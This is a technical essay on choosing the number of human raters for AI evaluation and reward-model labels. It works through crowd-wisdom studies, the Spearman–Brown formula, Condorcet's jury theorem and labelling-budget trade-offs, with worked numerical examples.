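Repeat guesses were more useful when players waited between them. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 per cent when players entered both at the same moment, and by about 30 per cent when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. The researchers estimated that the part of the similarity between a person's guesses that fades with time halves about every eight days. At that rate, about 30 per cent of it would remain after the two weeks suggested for a pilot. However, raters who score hundreds of answers probably forget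 them sooner than players forget a guess with €100,000 at stake, and the hate-speech study found no further change after two weeks. Even if this part of the similarity faded completely, endless guesses from one person would be worth no more than one guess from each of two people.

These contests were not controlled experiments, because players chose when to guess again and were free to talk to each other. Each contest also had only one item, so the data cannot show how shared error varies across items, but they do show how large it can be. In 2015, the geometric mean (the average that suits a logarithmic scale) of more than 400,000 guesses was 86 per cent too high and no more accurate than about half of the individual guesses.

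In a laboratory, repeats were worth even less. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, asked 144 people factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and had them answer each question five times in a row. Averaged over six questions, an unlimited number of answers from one person would be worth as much as one answer each from 1.28 people. The figure ranged from 0.88 to 2.70 between questions, with only 48 people answering each one, so a ratio of O to P from one kind of item may not hold for another. Rauhut and Lorenz also reject an earlier method that counted each repeat as a fixed fraction of a new person. That method implies that one person's repeated answers will eventually be as accurate as the whole crowd's, but averaging them doesn't remove that person's persistent error.

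Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, controlled the task more tightly. They showed 63 online workers a box of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each worker saw six quantities ten times each, in a new arrangement every time. They then fitted the curve a/t + b to the mean squared error of the average of t guesses, once for guesses from the same person (the inner crowd) and once for guesses from different people (the outer crowd).

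They call b the crowd's bias, the error that would remain after infinitely many guesses. It is S for the outer crowd and S + P for the inner crowd, where one person's average keeps her persistent error as well as the shared one. Likewise, a is P + O for the outer crowd but only O for the inner one.

Errors in this experiment are expressed as fractions of the true number. The fitted values were a = 0.05 and b = 0.09 for the inner crowd, and a = 0.10 and b = 0.045 for the outer crowd. This gives S = 0.045, P = 0.045 and O = 0.05. P + O should equal the outer crowd's a, and its value of 0.095 is close to 0.10. The typical error would fall to 30 per cent of the true number with infinitely many guesses from one person, and to 21 per cent with guesses from infinitely many people.

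In a second experiment, 62 new workers first did twelve practice rounds in which they learned the right answer. The outer crowd's b fell to 0.003 and its a to 0.024. For the inner crowd, b was 0.021, and a was so small that the researchers concluded that asking the same person again no longer helped. Each trained worker gave nearly the same answer every time, but the workers still differed from one another.

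In the terms used here, ρ fell from about 0.3 to about 0.1, and the limit on the effective number of raters rose from about three to about nine. The effective number compares a group with one member of the same pool, so it doesn't measure how accurate either pool is. A single trained worker had a mean squared error of about 0.027, well below the 0.045 that an unlimited number of untrained workers would have reached. The workers were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, but the difference is large, and twelve practice rounds take little time.

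### The Spearman–Brown formula

Researchers who choose a number of raters often do so without any reference items. They use a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability q:

k = q(1 − r)/(r(1 − q)).

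Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) chose the number of raters for *PainterBench* this way. They had 14 AI models turn unfinished shapes into drawings, and asked crowd workers how creative and how recognisable the drawings were. With their target of 0.75, the formula becomes k = 3(1 − r)/r. A pilot with 30 drawings gave an r of 0.33 for creativity, which requires seven raters. Because 30 drawings is a small sample, they used the lower 95 per cent confidence bound, 0.21, and paid for twelve raters per drawing. With 3,000 drawings and two questions, the total was 72,000 ratings.

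The twelve ratings reached a reliability of 0.80 for creativity, between the 0.85 predicted from the pilot's best estimate and the 0.76 predicted from the lower bound. However, the predictions used a measure that accounts for differences in severity, which the final measure ignores. Planning from the lower bound is a good habit whichever formula developers use.

Reliability counts shared error as signal, as the previous section explained. For an average of k ratings it is

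(V + S)/(V + S + (P + O)/k).

As k grows, this approaches 1 however large S is. The Spearman–Brown formula therefore gives the number of raters needed to reproduce the score the whole pool would give, not the number needed to come close to the target value.

In the running example r = 0.75, and a target reliability of 0.95 requires seven raters, whose average has a mean squared error of 0.71. With S = 1.5, which raised the reliability of one rating to 0.79 in the previous section, the formula gives only six raters, whose average has a mean squared error of 1.75. The developer therefore collects fewer ratings from a worse pool, and the error is about two and a half times as large even though the reliability still meets the target.

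The number of raters needed also depends on V. If the answers in the job were more alike, so that V was 1 instead of 4, r would fall to 0.5 and a target of 0.95 would take 19 raters instead of seven, even though the raters' errors would be the same. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines an extreme case, a benchmark in which three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for sentences. The choice of model accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in scores, while differences in annotators' general severity accounted for 22.1 per cent. The study calculates that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators and 0.9 would take 70. With three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough, because an annotator's general severity affects every sentence she rates.

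The formula also assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five AI judges and states that any added judge must be as reliable as the others and correlate equally with them. Its judges came from different providers, so the study treats the projected reliability as an upper bound.

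When raters do resemble each other, the formula predicts agreement well. *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision* (2026) tested it on panels drawn from five AI models and found agreement of 0.73, 0.80 and 0.85 for panels of two, three and four, where the formula predicted 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83. But the researchers warn that these values measure how far the panel is from the truth only if the models share no systematic biases, an assumption they consider almost certainly false.

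The standard error of a mean rating also leaves out any error shared by everyone in the rater pool. *SHOE* (2026), which proposes a way to score descriptions of people interacting with objects, collected five ratings per item on a scale from 0 to 4. Ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of 0.76, so the standard error of their mean was 0.76/√5 = 0.34, and the study concluded that five annotators were enough. Squaring 0.34 gives about 0.12, which estimates (P + O)/R, the variance in the average across different sets of five people from the pool.

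Averaging is still nearly always better than relying on one person. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people made biased predictions about sports results, and found that the group's average beat its individual members even though the average was not particularly accurate.

Whether a reliability target is enough depends on what the scores are for. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wanted to know how creative ordinary people find a drawing, so the pool's consensus was a reasonable thing to estimate. For the proof with a gap, the target value is 3 but the pool's usual score is 6, so a reliability of 0.95 would only mean that seven raters come close to 6.

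## Calculating the number of raters for votes and preferences

When raters mark a proof as valid or invalid, or choose the better of two answers, the developer usually keeps the label that gets more votes. Extra raters always lower the expected squared error of an average score, but they can make a majority label less accurate if most raters in the pool would mislabel some items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

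The usual argument for large votes comes from Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, state his jury theorem with two assumptions:

- Every juror is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- The votes are independent given the truth. Someone who already knew whether the defendant was guilty could not predict one juror's vote any better after hearing another's.

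The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the jury grows. For an odd number of voters n, it is the sum of

C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. For three voters, this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each voter is right 78 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 87.6 per cent of the time, a majority of five 92.6 per cent and a majority of fifteen 99.2 per cent.

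Adding votes reduces the chance of a wrong majority much more slowly when p is close to one half. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, shows that this chance is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²) with n votes. With p = 0.55, it takes about 1,400 votes to bring this bound down to one in a thousand. By the same argument, if p is below one half, the majority of a large number of votes is almost certain to be wrong.

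The number of voters should be odd. If a coin settles ties, four voters are exactly as accurate as three.

### When some items mislead most raters

Suppose raters label proofs as valid or invalid. On 80 per cent of the items, each rater is right with probability 0.9. The other 20 per cent are misleading, like the fluent proof with a gap, and each rater is right with probability 0.3. The votes are independent given the item. These numbers are also invented.

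A single rater is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of the time. A developer who knew only this average might put it into the jury formula and expect 92.6 per cent accuracy from five raters, but would get 82.6 per cent.

| Raters | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items | Right overall | Jury formula with p = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
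| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% | 92.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 81.5% | 98.1% |
| Endless | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

Accuracy peaks at five raters. By then the majority is right about nearly all the ordinary items, so adding raters helps little there. On the misleading items, the majority is still right by chance 16.3 per cent of the time, and more raters would lower that percentage.

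The exact turning point comes from asking what two more voters can change. If there are already 2k + 1 voters, the new pair matters only when the existing majority is a single vote and both newcomers take the other side. Subtracting the cases where they spoil a right result from those where they rescue a wrong one gives the change in accuracy on an item:

C(2k + 1, k) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ⁺¹ × (2p − 1).

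This is positive when p is above one half and negative when below. It shrinks with each new pair, and shrinks faster when p(1 − p) is smaller. Since p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the ordinary items and 0.21 for the misleading ones, the gains fade faster than the losses. Weighted by how common each kind of item is, the gain divided by the loss is 8 × (3/7)ᵏ⁺¹. This ratio is 3.4 for the step from one rater to three, 1.5 from three to five, and 0.6 from five to seven.

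Some pools have no such peak. If raters were right with probability 0.7 on the ordinary items and 0.1 on the misleading ones, accuracy would rise from 58 per cent with one rater to 67 per cent with five and 74 per cent with eleven, and would approach 80 per cent as more were added. A single rater would already be wrong about most of the misleading items, so adding raters could reduce accuracy on those items only slightly. Accuracy eventually falls only if the vote is closer to an even split on misleading items than on ordinary ones.

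### Why wrong labels look more certain

With eleven raters, the most common result on a misleading item is eight votes for the wrong label and three for the right one. If the jury theorem's assumptions hold and both labels are equally likely beforehand, each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p). With p = 0.78, this factor is about 3.5, so a five-vote margin gives odds of about 560 to 1, or 99.8 per cent confidence in the majority's label.

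In the example, an 8–3 majority is right only 53 per cent of the time. Nearly all raters agree on ordinary items, so only about 7 per cent of those items produce eight right votes and three wrong ones, while about 26 per cent of misleading items produce eight wrong votes and three right ones. A 7–4 majority is right 27 per cent of the time. As the developer adds raters, the typical margin for the wrong label on misleading items grows, and the formula gives higher confidence in that label.

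The extra votes still contain information, but the majority rule keeps only the winner. Someone who knew how this pool behaves could treat a 7–4 split as a warning. Some methods of combining labels use such patterns, for example by also asking raters to predict how others will answer.

Training a reward model on majority votes instead of single votes can also make it more confident in a mistake. Suppose the training data include many similar pairs of answers, and 70 per cent of raters prefer the worse answer in each pair. If the developer trains on single votes, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the worse answer scores ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the better one. If the developer trains on the majority of eleven votes, 92 per cent of the labels favour the worse answer, and the best-fitting gap is about 2.5.

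### What a large vote converges on

Dietrich and List wrote their paper because they found the jury theorem's conclusion unrealistic. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, all the jurors see the same hair, and adding jurors doesn't add evidence.

In their example, an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". She concludes that the evidence is misleading and expects the eleventh juror to vote the same way. The votes are therefore not independent given the truth.

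Dietrich and List assume instead that votes are independent given the evidence. They also assume that, whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth. They prove that, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors therefore reduces the error from individual misreadings but not the error from misleading evidence.

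Even a unanimous verdict has limited weight in this model. Let r be the probability of guilt before the vote, a the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and b the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. As a unanimous jury grows, the probability of guilt approaches

1/(1 + [(1 − r)/r] × [(1 − b)/a]).

With r = 0.5 and a = b = 0.9, this is 0.9. A court that requires 95 per cent confidence could not convict even if ten million jurors unanimously voted guilty.

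Raters are in the jurors' position when an answer contains a plausible false claim that they cannot check. The proof with a gap differs because the gap is on the page and an ideal reader would find it. In this case, the assumption that each rater will probably read the evidence well is false. As raters are added, their majority converges on the pool's usual reading, which can be worse than the best reading of the same text.

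Aksu covers both situations by treating everything the voters share as a common cause that sets p in each case. As the number of votes grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which p is below one half, which is 20 per cent in the example. If p is always above one half, that probability still falls to zero, and correlation between the votes only slows the fall. Dietrich and List report that in earlier models, too, the majority converges on the truth as the number of votes grows, provided the votes are not too highly correlated. These include a 1992 model by Krishna Ladha in which votes depend on a few dominant schools of thought.

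A developer cannot work out how many raters to use from the correlation between their votes. In the example, the correlation between two raters being right about the same item is 0.34, which caps the effective number of raters at about three. A second pool could have the same average accuracy and the same correlation if its raters were right with probability 0.51 on 44 per cent of the items and 0.993 on the rest. In that pool, there is no item that most of the raters get wrong. A majority vote of five raters would be right 78.8 per cent of the time, less often than in the first pool, but with thousands of raters it would approach 100 per cent. To tell the two pools apart, the developer has to find out how often most raters are wrong about an item.

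### A crowd that bet on favourites

Crowds sometimes favor the wrong answer on a whole class of questions. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment over a full season of American professional football, in which fans wagered more than $20,000 on their predictions. The fans bet against a point spread, the margin by which the stronger team has to win for a bet on it to pay. Simmons's Data Colada blog post *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest* gives the example of a game in which the New England Patriots had to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers by more than 6.5 points.

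Bookmakers try to set the spread so that the favourite has an even chance of beating it. The spreads in the experiment put favourites at a disadvantage, but the crowd still chose them more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage. Simmons argues in the blog post that people first consider the easier question of which team will win, and rarely abandon that first impression. If most bettors do this, a larger crowd will choose the favourite more reliably.

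The bias grew over the season, even as people gained practice. Simmons and colleagues found this consistent with how people explained their successes and failures, which rewarded intuitive choices. The bias also seems to extend beyond ordinary fans. When Simmons took part in a prediction contest at the Wharton business school, all of his colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. This was an office contest rather than an experiment, but it involved 239 predictions over 16 weeks.

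The bias disappeared and predictions became more accurate when the crowd estimated the difference in points instead of choosing a side. A developer who compares answers could ask raters to score each one and then calculate which is better, although football bets alone don't show that this would work for proofs.

### When small groups beat large ones

The evidence that a smaller group can do better comes mostly from models. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, uses simulations and mathematics to show that groups of moderate size are often the most accurate across tasks of varying difficulty. The model assumes that most tasks are easy, that most people are wrong about a few, and that a group cannot tell in advance which kind it will face. The group is a random sample of a larger crowd and decides by majority. Accuracy then peaks at a moderate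 size for the same reason as in the proof example. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a fuller treatment that the three published that year.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, puts the best size at around five to seven people. That range depends on the mix of tasks, so a developer still needs to do the calculation with their own items. The researchers also argue that such mixes occur in political, medical and financial decisions and in general knowledge tests. This makes the model's assumptions more plausible, but a direct test would assign people to groups of different sizes and compare the results.

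In another model, Kao and Couzin (2014) found that small groups may decide better than large ones in complex environments, according to the review *Majority rules*. The review suggests the reason is that individuals' information is not independent, so the result need not contradict Condorcet. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* describes a similar model, in which animals in a group use two cues. All the animals get the same information from one cue, and each samples the other independently. Accuracy first rises with group size as independent information accumulates, then falls as the shared cue dominates the decision.

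The proof example fits this description if a rater judges by how well the proof reads 60 per cent of the time and checks the reasoning the other 40 per cent. Suppose that judging by how the proof reads gives every rater the same answer and is right on 80 per cent of items, while a rater's own check is right 75 per cent of the time on any item. A rater is then right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 on items where the shared answer is right, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 on the rest. As the number of raters grows, the majority vote converges on the shared answer, which is right on 80 per cent of items.

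If the same raters always checked the reasoning, each would be right 75 per cent of the time instead of 78. But their errors would be independent, so a majority of five would be right 89.6 per cent of the time instead of 82.6. A developer who compared the two methods by testing raters individually would choose the one that makes the majority less accurate.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the benefit of voting depends on the item. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person. In an exploratory analysis, combining responses helped most on items that people got right about 70 per cent of the time. The jury formula predicts a similar pattern. With eleven votes, accuracy rises from 70 to 92 per cent, but only from 95 to almost 100 per cent on an easy item and from 52 to 55 per cent on one where people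 are nearly guessing. In one of the experiments, combining responses lowered accuracy on pairs that showed different people, because judgments had shifted strongly towards "same person".

### Votes about preferences

Galesic limits her advice to questions with a right answer and does not recommend small groups for elections, where people want different things. If the target is what most future users prefer, and the raters are a random sample of those users, most of the pool cannot be wrong about an item, so more votes always bring the result closer to the target.

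Adding raters may improve a majority vote only slowly. If 60 per cent of users prefer answer B, a majority of five raters picks B 68 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Few developers would pay for 101 raters, and they seldom need to, because 40 per cent of users would be happy with the other answer.

If the developer cares more about the 60 per cent share than about which answer wins, each vote counts as a score of 0 or 1, and the formulas for numerical scores apply. The standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 15 percentage points with eleven raters and 5 with a hundred.

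There will again be misleading items if the pool of raters differs from the users. For example, professional programmers might prefer a short piece of code without comments where most users would want an explanation. Adding more programmers would then only make the wrong label more certain.

### Choosing the number from a pilot

For labels that can be right or wrong, a developer can find the peak with the reference items from the pilot:

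1. Have about eleven raters label every reference item, working alone, and count the right votes on each.
2. Work out the share of items on which most raters were wrong.
3. For each odd number n up to the number of pilot raters, calculate how often a majority of n of them would have been right.
4. Choose the smallest n whose accuracy is close to the highest, for example within half a percentage point.

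The share in step 2 gives the approximate error of a very large vote. In the example, the estimate from eleven raters would average 18.5 per cent rather than 20, because the majority would be right by chance on a few misleading items.

Step 3 needs no assumption about how many kinds of item there are. If c of R raters were right about an item, the probability that n of them, picked at random, give a right majority is the sum of

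C(c, j) × C(R − c, n − j)/C(R, n)

over every j greater than n/2. For an item that four of eleven raters got right, this is 36 per cent with one rater, 28 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five. Averaging over the items gives the accuracy for each n.

The next table gives the results for different shares of misleading items, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 as before.

| Misleading items | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Peak | Endless raters | Smallest number within half a point of the peak |
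|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 95.4% with nine | 95% | 5 |
| 10% | 84.0% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 91.0% with seven | 90% | 5 |
| 20% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% with five | 80% | 3 |
| 30% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 74.3% | 74.5% with three | 70% | 3 |
| 40% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% with three | 60% | 3 |

The developer needs only a rough estimate of the share of items that mislead the pool. With 50 reference items and a true share of 20 per cent, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the pilot estimate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. The developer would then use five raters for the lower estimate or three for the higher, but these differ in accuracy by only half a percentage point when the true share is 20 per cent. The pilot can also rule out an unrealistic accuracy goal. If a fifth of the items mislead this pool, no number of its raters will reach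 90 per cent accuracy by majority vote.

With three raters, the developer can ask the third only when the first two disagree. This never changes the majority label, and in the example it reduces the average from three votes per item to 2.2.

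## Spending a labelling budget on more examples or on more raters per example

The calculations so far maximize the accuracy of each item's label. But a developer who trains a model usually wants accurate scores for answers that nobody has rated, which the model produces by fitting a pattern to many examples (an example is an item together with its labels). Fitting already averages errors, because opposite mistakes in different examples offset each other. One label per example can therefore be enough, and the summarization team usually collected only one.

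### Errors that more examples remove

The simplest possible model gives every answer of one kind the same score, the average of all their labels. Suppose it has n examples with m labels each, and every label comes from a different rater. Measured from the best single score for these answers, its mean squared error is

[W + (P + O)/m]/n,

where W is the variance between examples that repeated labels cannot remove. One part of W is shared item error. The other is misfit, the variance of the target values around the best score that a model of this kind could give them.

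Since n divides the whole expression, more examples reduce every term. That includes shared item error, which adding raters from the same pool can't reduce on a single item. For example, the whole pool might rate one answer too low because of an ambiguous word and another too high because of a lucky turn of phrase, and these errors roughly cancel in the fit.

They do not cancel if the error follows a feature that the model can detect, such as length. Suppose that half of S in the running example, 0.25, comes from a habit of giving longer answers more points, and that the rest is unrelated to any feature. The developer fits a straight line that predicts the score from the length. With one label per example and no misfit, the mean squared error of this line is about

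0.25 + 2 × (0.25 + 1.5)/n,

where the 2 stands for the two numbers that define a line. The error is 0.285 with 100 examples and 0.254 with 1,000, and it never falls below 0.25. Putting ten labels on each of the 100 examples would only lower it from 0.285 to 0.258. The line includes the pool's bonus for length because nothing in the labels distinguishes that bonus from real quality.

A reward model can also use fluency as a feature. If the raters in the pool miss gaps in fluent proofs, a model trained on their labels will learn to overrate fluent proofs, and more examples labelled by the same pool will reinforce that error.

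### Raters per example and raters in the whole dataset

The rater who dislikes lists also makes errors that depend on a feature of the example. If she labels every example, the model learns her dislike, no matter how many examples there are. Having other people label some of them brings what the model learns closer to the raters' average taste.

Suppose raters' tastes about lists vary with a standard deviation of one point, and D raters share the work equally, with items assigned at random. The taste the model learns will typically differ from the pool's average by 1/√D points, which is 0.45 with five raters and 0.1 with 100. This error doesn't depend on the number of examples or the number of labels per example. A developer who gets one label on each of 10,000 examples from a group of 100 raters will have a typical error of 0.1 from this source. Having the same five people each label every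 example would cost five times as much and leave a typical error of 0.45.

A dataset's total number of raters can be much larger than its number of raters per item. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, which Homan, Korn and colleagues analyse in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) gives that dataset's total as 17,280 raters. The paper also uses DICES, a set of 350 conversations rated for safety, where the same 123 people rated every conversation. DICES has about 25 times as many raters per item as the Stanford dataset but less than a hundredth as many raters overall.

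The number of raters can overstate how well a dataset averages out individual tastes if some raters do much more work than others. If rater r supplies a share wᵣ of the labels, the dataset averages tastes as well as 1/Σwᵣ² raters with equal workloads would. For example, if one person supplies half the labels and 50 others supply 1% each, Σwᵣ² is 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255, so the 51 raters are equivalent to about four. Limiting how many labels each person may give prevents this.

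Assigning examples to raters at random also matters. If one person labels all the programming answers, the model will learn her tastes in programming, even if hundreds of others label the rest.

### How many labels to buy per example

Let each example cost cₓ before anyone labels it, and let each label cost cₗ. The cost cₓ might cover writing the prompt and generating the answers. Then n examples with m labels each cost n(cₓ + cₗm). Multiplying this by the mean squared error cancels n and leaves

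[W + (P + O)/m](cₓ + cₗm).

As with repeat ratings, the best choice for a fixed budget makes this product as small as possible. That happens when the two terms that depend on m, Wcₗm and (P + O)cₓ/m, are equal, which gives

m = √(cₓ(P + O)/(cₗW)).

In the running example with no misfit and no shared error that follows a feature, P + O = 1.5 and W = 0.5. If an example costs as much as ten labels, the formula gives √30 ≈ 5.5, and five or six labels per example are equally good. If an example costs the same as one label, the formula gives 1.7, so two labels per example are best. The next table compares what each plan costs to reach the same accuracy, with the cheapest plan in each row set to 100.

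| Cost of an example | One label | Two | Three | Five | Ten | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of a label | 100 | 115 | 133 | 173 | 276 | 1 |
| One label | 107 | 100 | 107 | 128 | 191 | 2 |
| Ten labels | 183 | 125 | 108 | 100 | 108 | 5 or 6 |
| Fifty labels | 263 | 168 | 137 | 114 | 101 | 12 |

Costs change little near the best number of raters per example, so rough estimates of W and P + O are enough. The expensive mistakes, at the edges of the table, are buying ten labels per example when examples cost almost nothing and buying only one when they cost a great deal.

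A second label is worth its price if the price of an example, cₓ, is greater than 2cₗW/(P + O), which here is two thirds of the price of a label. An example may cost less than that when a language model writes both answers and prompts are plentiful. Several labels per example make sense when specialists have to write the prompts, which makes examples expensive, or when only a few hundred suitable prompts exist.

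The developer can estimate W without reference items by training a model on part of the data and comparing its predictions with single labels on held-out examples. With enough training data, the mean squared difference is close to W + P + O, so subtracting the pilot's estimate of P + O leaves an estimate of W. If the mean squared difference is 3.5, W is 2.0, and an example that costs as much as ten labels should get three labels instead of five. If the model fits poorly, the developer should buy more examples, because extra labels per example do not reduce misfit. This estimate of W excludes any shared error that the model has learned from a feature. That exclusion is correct because buying more examples or more labels per example would not reduce that error.

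The rule assumes that the developer trains on the average of numerical labels and that the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A large network that memorises individual labels may not behave this way. The rule also assumes that the errors in different examples are independent, which requires many raters across the dataset. It treats every example as equally noisy and useful, but a developer might do better to put extra labels only on the difficult ones.

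### Separate labels or a majority label

A developer who has bought several labels per example can train on all of them or only on their majority vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares these two methods for binary labels.

In their model, each item has a list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of those features. Items with positive scores belong in the positive class and items with negative scores in the negative class. All labellers use the same weights. In the basic version, a labeller chooses the positive class with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ), the logistic curve, which is 50 per cent for a score of 0 and 88 per cent for a score of 2.

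The developer does not know the weights and estimates them from n examples with m labels each, using logistic regression, which assumes this same curve. The researchers look at two kinds of error. If the weights are wrong relative to one another, the model puts some items in the wrong class. If they are in the right proportions but all too large, the classes are right but the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, so they are not calibrated.

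Suppose there are n examples with m labels each. When the curve is correct and the features follow a normal distribution, training on all the labels makes the variance of the classification error proportional to 1/(nm), so a thousand examples with ten labels each are as good as ten thousand with one. Training on majority votes makes the variance proportional to 1/(n√m), so going from one label per example to 100 divides it by about 10 rather than 100.

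Taking a majority vote loses information because a label helps estimate the weights only when its value was uncertain beforehand. With many raters per example, the majority is predictable unless the example's score is very close to zero. With m raters, only about one example in √m is close enough, and the others add almost nothing to the fit.

Training on majority votes also harms calibration because it exaggerates the scores, as the Bradley–Terry example in the previous section showed. Here the scores grow roughly in proportion to √m, so they would be about five times larger with 100 labels per example than with four. Cheng and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the right scale from majority labels alone without knowing how many people voted and what curve their votes followed. Anyone who publishes a dataset should therefore include the individual labels.

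The advantage of separate labels over a majority vote depends on how difficult the items are. It is small when most scores are near zero, so that labels are close to coin tosses, and larger when few are. In very easy problems, adding voters can make the majority-vote estimate worse, because the majority labels separate the classes so cleanly that many different sets of weights fit them.

### When the model of the labellers is wrong

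Real labellers may not follow the logistic curve. For example, some might click the wrong button one time in twenty, however obvious the answer is. The model is then misspecified, and Cheng and colleagues' ranking of the two methods reverses.

The variance from training on all the labels becomes proportional to (L + v/m)/n, where v comes from the randomness of the labels and L from the difference between the assumed curve and the real one. This has the same form as the expression behind the budget rule, with L replacing W. More labels per example reduce v/m but not L. The variance from training on majority votes still falls as 1/√m, because the vote keeps only the sign of the score and discards the details of the curve.

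| | Training on all labels | Training on majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct curve: variance of classification error | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/√m |
| Wrong curve: variance of classification error | levels off | falls as 1/√m |
| Scale of the scores | does not grow with m | grows as √m |

With few labels per example, v/m may still be much larger than L, so majority votes may not be the better choice even if the curve is slightly wrong. The researchers also show that a developer with a consistent estimate of each labeller's curve recovers the 1/m rate.

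All of this assumes that labels are independent given the item's features. If an ambiguous word misled every rater about an item, and the features did not capture it, the labels on that item would err together and the 1/m rate would fail. The researchers also assume that every rater is more likely than not to choose the right class on every item, which excludes the fluent proofs that most of a pool misjudges. If raters misjudge them because of a feature such as fluency, both methods will learn the pool's weights, which reward fluency, with increasing precision. The theory helps a developer decide how to use the labels they have, but not whether the pool's opinion is correct.

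Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They varied the number of labels used in training from 1 to 35 per photograph. More labels improved both methods, but training on all the labels gave better classification and calibration. In a larger collection of 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each, the labellers were unanimous on more than 80 per cent of the images, and the methods hardly differed. On the 441 images where at most 90 per cent of labellers agreed, using all the labels was again better.

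In the bird experiment, the researchers counted an error whenever the model's class differed from a labeller's, so a model that had learned a mistake made by most labellers would have scored well. A third experiment had a known truth, but a neural network generated its labels as independent draws from the assumed curve, so the theory's main assumptions were guaranteed to hold.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, reach a similar recommendation from different assumptions. In their model, labels are again independent, and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. They conclude that keeping labels separate is better when there are few labellers or many errors. A majority vote of three labels lowers a 20 per cent error rate to 10.4 per cent, but a 40 per cent rate only to 35.2 per cent. In the second case, the developer gives up two thirds of the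 labels for little gain in accuracy.

Wei and colleagues find that separate labels help most when labels are noisy, while Cheng and colleagues find that they help most when labels are fairly clean. Wei and colleagues compare worst-case limits on the error, which may be far from the error in practice, whereas Cheng and colleagues calculate what happens as the number of examples grows very large. A developer who has stored the individual labels can train on both separate and combined labels and compare the results on reference items.

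### Reward models trained on randomly flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how random labelling errors affect reward models. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30 per cent of the pairs swapped, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their best accuracy.

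These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that peaked at 70 per cent accuracy and kept 78.9 per cent of that would be right 55 per cent of the time. In most of the results, though, the models kept more than 90 per cent of their peak accuracy.

Random flips make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If a fraction f of the labels flip, a preference that raters hold with probability p shows up in the data with probability f + (1 − 2f)p. With f = 0.3, an 80 per cent preference becomes a 62 per cent one. The models' predicted probabilities also clustered closer to one half as the researchers flipped more labels.

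The flips shrink the distance from an even split to 0.4 of its original size, so the model needs about 1/0.4², or six times, as many examples to learn the preference equally well. That is a little over two and a half doublings. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, doubling the number of examples raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 per cent on average, depending on the model. Losing two and a half doublings should therefore lower accuracy by roughly 6 to 12 per cent, and the actual drop was between 5.6 and 15.1 per cent.

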